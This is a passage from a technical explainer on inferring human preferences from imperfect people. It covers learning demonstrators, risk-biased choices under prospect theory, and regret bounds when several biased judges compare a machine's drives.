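where f(T) grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. A machine can match this person by guessing that the best action is whatever they did last time. It repeats their losses one round late and may lose up to 1 in the first round, so its own total regret is at most 1 + f(T). In a task with several states, the limit is the number of states plus f(T).

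The machine learns little else about the reward. Suppose a driver takes the paved road every day. The rewards of the paved and rough roads could be 1 and 0, or both 0.5, and the driver would have no regret in either case. These two possibilities are 0.71 apart, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them, however many days the machine watches. The uncertainty does no harm until something changes. If a 0.2 toll is added to the paved road, the driver should pay it if the rewards are 1 and 0, but switch to the rough road if both are 0.5.

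In the second model, the person follows the choice model from the first section, using an estimate of the reward that gradually approaches the truth. As in the section on fifty maps, how often they take the worse road then shows how much worse it is. The machine counts the choices N(a) and N(b) and estimates

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log( N(a) / N(b) )

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's errors add up to order √T over T rounds, the machine's errors do too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the machine's average error shrinks to zero. The bound is weaker when the person takes some actions very rarely, because the machine then has few examples of those actions to count.

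The route example from the first section shows which errors disappear with more data. From start A, a driver with a true cost per rough stretch of c = 3 and β = 1 takes the paved road 88% of the time. Suppose the driver chose at random on the first 100 trips. The machine estimates c at 2.84 after 1,000 trips and 2.98 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the data. But if the machine assumes β is 2, its estimate settles at 2.5. It will then take a rough stretch that saves 2.8 minutes, even though this driver would rather avoid it.

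In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) had earlier measured how ignoring the person's learning affects the inferred reward, though they did not measure regret. They simulated a demonstrator learning its way around a 5×5 grid with a hole and two rewarding cells. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, a Bayesian IRL learner that assumed a fixed policy still gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. A learner that allowed for the demonstrator's learning did much better, even if it had the details wrong. For one type of demonstrator, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most of the settings they tried.

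The early demonstrations did the most damage, which supports the common habit of letting people practise before recording them. But early demonstrations can be informative if the machine knows that the person is learning. Giles and Chan describe someone who picks one of two actions and receives an apple or a banana. If the fruit is random, an expert has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets a banana and switches actions probably prefers apples.

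Some demonstrators never become optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes that each demonstrator's loss is at most ε, and keeps every reward function consistent with that bound. As with β, someone has to supply ε. The paper gives conditions for recovering the rewards that an optimal demonstrator would have revealed. Either some behaviour must be close to optimal, or the demonstrations must cover enough of the task.

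### People who fear rare accidents

Comparisons can also mislead when outcomes are uncertain. Most learning methods assume that people weigh each outcome by its probability, but behavioural economists have found that people give rare events too much weight and feel losses more than equal gains. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied the effect of leaving these biases out of the learner's model.

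They used cumulative prospect theory, in which a gain x counts as x^α and a loss of the same size counts as −λx^η, where λ is above 1. A single outcome with probability p receives the weight

w(p) = exp( −( −ln p )^γ )

In the most risk-sensitive profile, γ is 0.5, α and η are 0.8 and λ is 3. With this γ, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.12. Suppose a motorway saves one minute on 99 days out of 100 and loses 20 minutes to a jam on the other day. On average it saves 0.79 minutes a day. Someone with this profile counts the 20-minute loss as 3 × 20^0.8, or about 33. They therefore value the motorway at about 0.90 − 0.12 × 33, or −3, and avoid it.

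A learner that assumes ordinary averaging can explain this choice only if a jam is at least as bad as losing 99 minutes. Suppose that one day a jam is certain and the only other road takes 50 minutes longer than usual. The person would sit through the jam. The learner takes the other road and loses 30 minutes, because it attributed the person's earlier choice to a strong dislike of jams rather than a fear of rare events.

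Tung and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot had seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers ran each action 50 times in each scene to estimate its possible outcomes, and described those outcomes by five features, including progress and collisions. Simulated teachers then compared pairs of actions. One teacher averaged outcomes in the ordinary way, and two followed prospect theory with different levels of risk sensitivity.

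The researchers measured action regret on scenes held out from training and averaged it over five runs. Action regret is the value of the action the teacher would choose minus the value of the action the learner picks. With risk-sensitive teachers, a learner that estimated the prospect theory parameters along with the reward had substantially lower regret than the ordinary learner, and its regret fell steadily with more comparisons. With the ordinary teacher, the ordinary learner did better, because the prospect theory learner had extra parameters to estimate.

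The score counts the teacher's choice as the right one. But if people would rather save time on average once someone had explained the odds, the robot should not copy their fear of rare jams. A learner that separates risk attitudes from rewards leaves open whether to copy that fear. Tung and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and have not yet tested the method on people.

### Several judges who are slightly wrong

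A car company might ask passengers, safety engineers and an automated critic to judge the same drive. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, ask how much such judges can help if each has its own bias. In each of K rounds, the machine drives once, a fixed reference policy drives once, and M judges each choose the better drive. An ideal judge would prefer the machine's drive with probability p*ₖ, and judge m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. The theory limits each judge's total deviation:

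Σ | pₖᵐ − p*ₖ | ≤ ω, summed over k = 1, …, K

Regret here is the shortfall in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the machine to the reference, so it can't exceed 1 per round. If the machine knows the dynamics, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has a cumulative regret of order

√(K/M) + ω

apart from logarithms and the number of features. No algorithm can guarantee an order lower than the larger of the two terms. The first term resembles the √T bound for reliable comparisons, and extra judges reduce it by averaging out random errors. They do not reduce the second.

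Over 10,000 rounds, again leaving out constants, ω is 10 if each judge is off by an average of 0.1 percentage points, and going from 4 judges to 100 lowers the bound from 60 to 20. If each is off by an average of one percentage point, ω is 100, and the same increase lowers the bound only from 150 to 110. If the average bias stays constant, ω grows in proportion to K, so in the worst case the loss per round never falls to zero.

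Treating biased answers as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard algorithm that pools all the answers has regret of order ω√K, capped at K. With ω = 10 and 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 60. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimate is still very uncertain, because a biased answer could distort the estimate most there.

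The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If the true value is higher than that limit, the only guarantee left is that regret cannot exceed K. If the machine also has to learn the dynamics, the bound gains another term that grows with √K. Adding judges does not reduce that term, because they all watch the same drive.

### Which errors more data can correct

| Wrong assumption | Effect of more data | Possible sign in the data |
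|---|---|---|
| A person who is still learning has a fixed policy | The error shrinks if the person eventually settles | Early and late choices differ |
| The person's favourite action shows how much better it is | The error persists | Very different rewards fit equally well |
| People add up the reward in a segment | Policies became near-optimal in the delivery task, once segments of different lengths were included | Another model predicts new choices better |
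| People weigh outcomes by their probability | Regret stayed higher in simulation | Rare and common risks imply different penalties |
| Every judge applies the ideal standard | The error persists if the average bias stays constant | Judges disagree with one another |

The signs in the last column appear only if the data are varied enough. If every comparison involves a 1% risk of a jam, a learner that exaggerates how bad jams are can fit the choices perfectly. Comparisons with a 50% risk would reveal the error. Similarly, if a driver takes the paved road from start A 88% of the time, both c = 3 with β = 1 and c = 2.5 with β = 2 fit. A choice about a rough stretch that saves one minute would distinguish the two pairs, because a driver with the first pair would avoid it 88% of the time and a driver with the second 95%.

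However, better predictions do not guarantee a better reward, as Milli and Dragan found with the coloured tiles. Checking whether judges disagree is also not enough, because judges who share a bias agree with one another. Detecting a shared bias requires independent evidence of what people want, which Knox and colleagues had only because they had taught their participants the reward.
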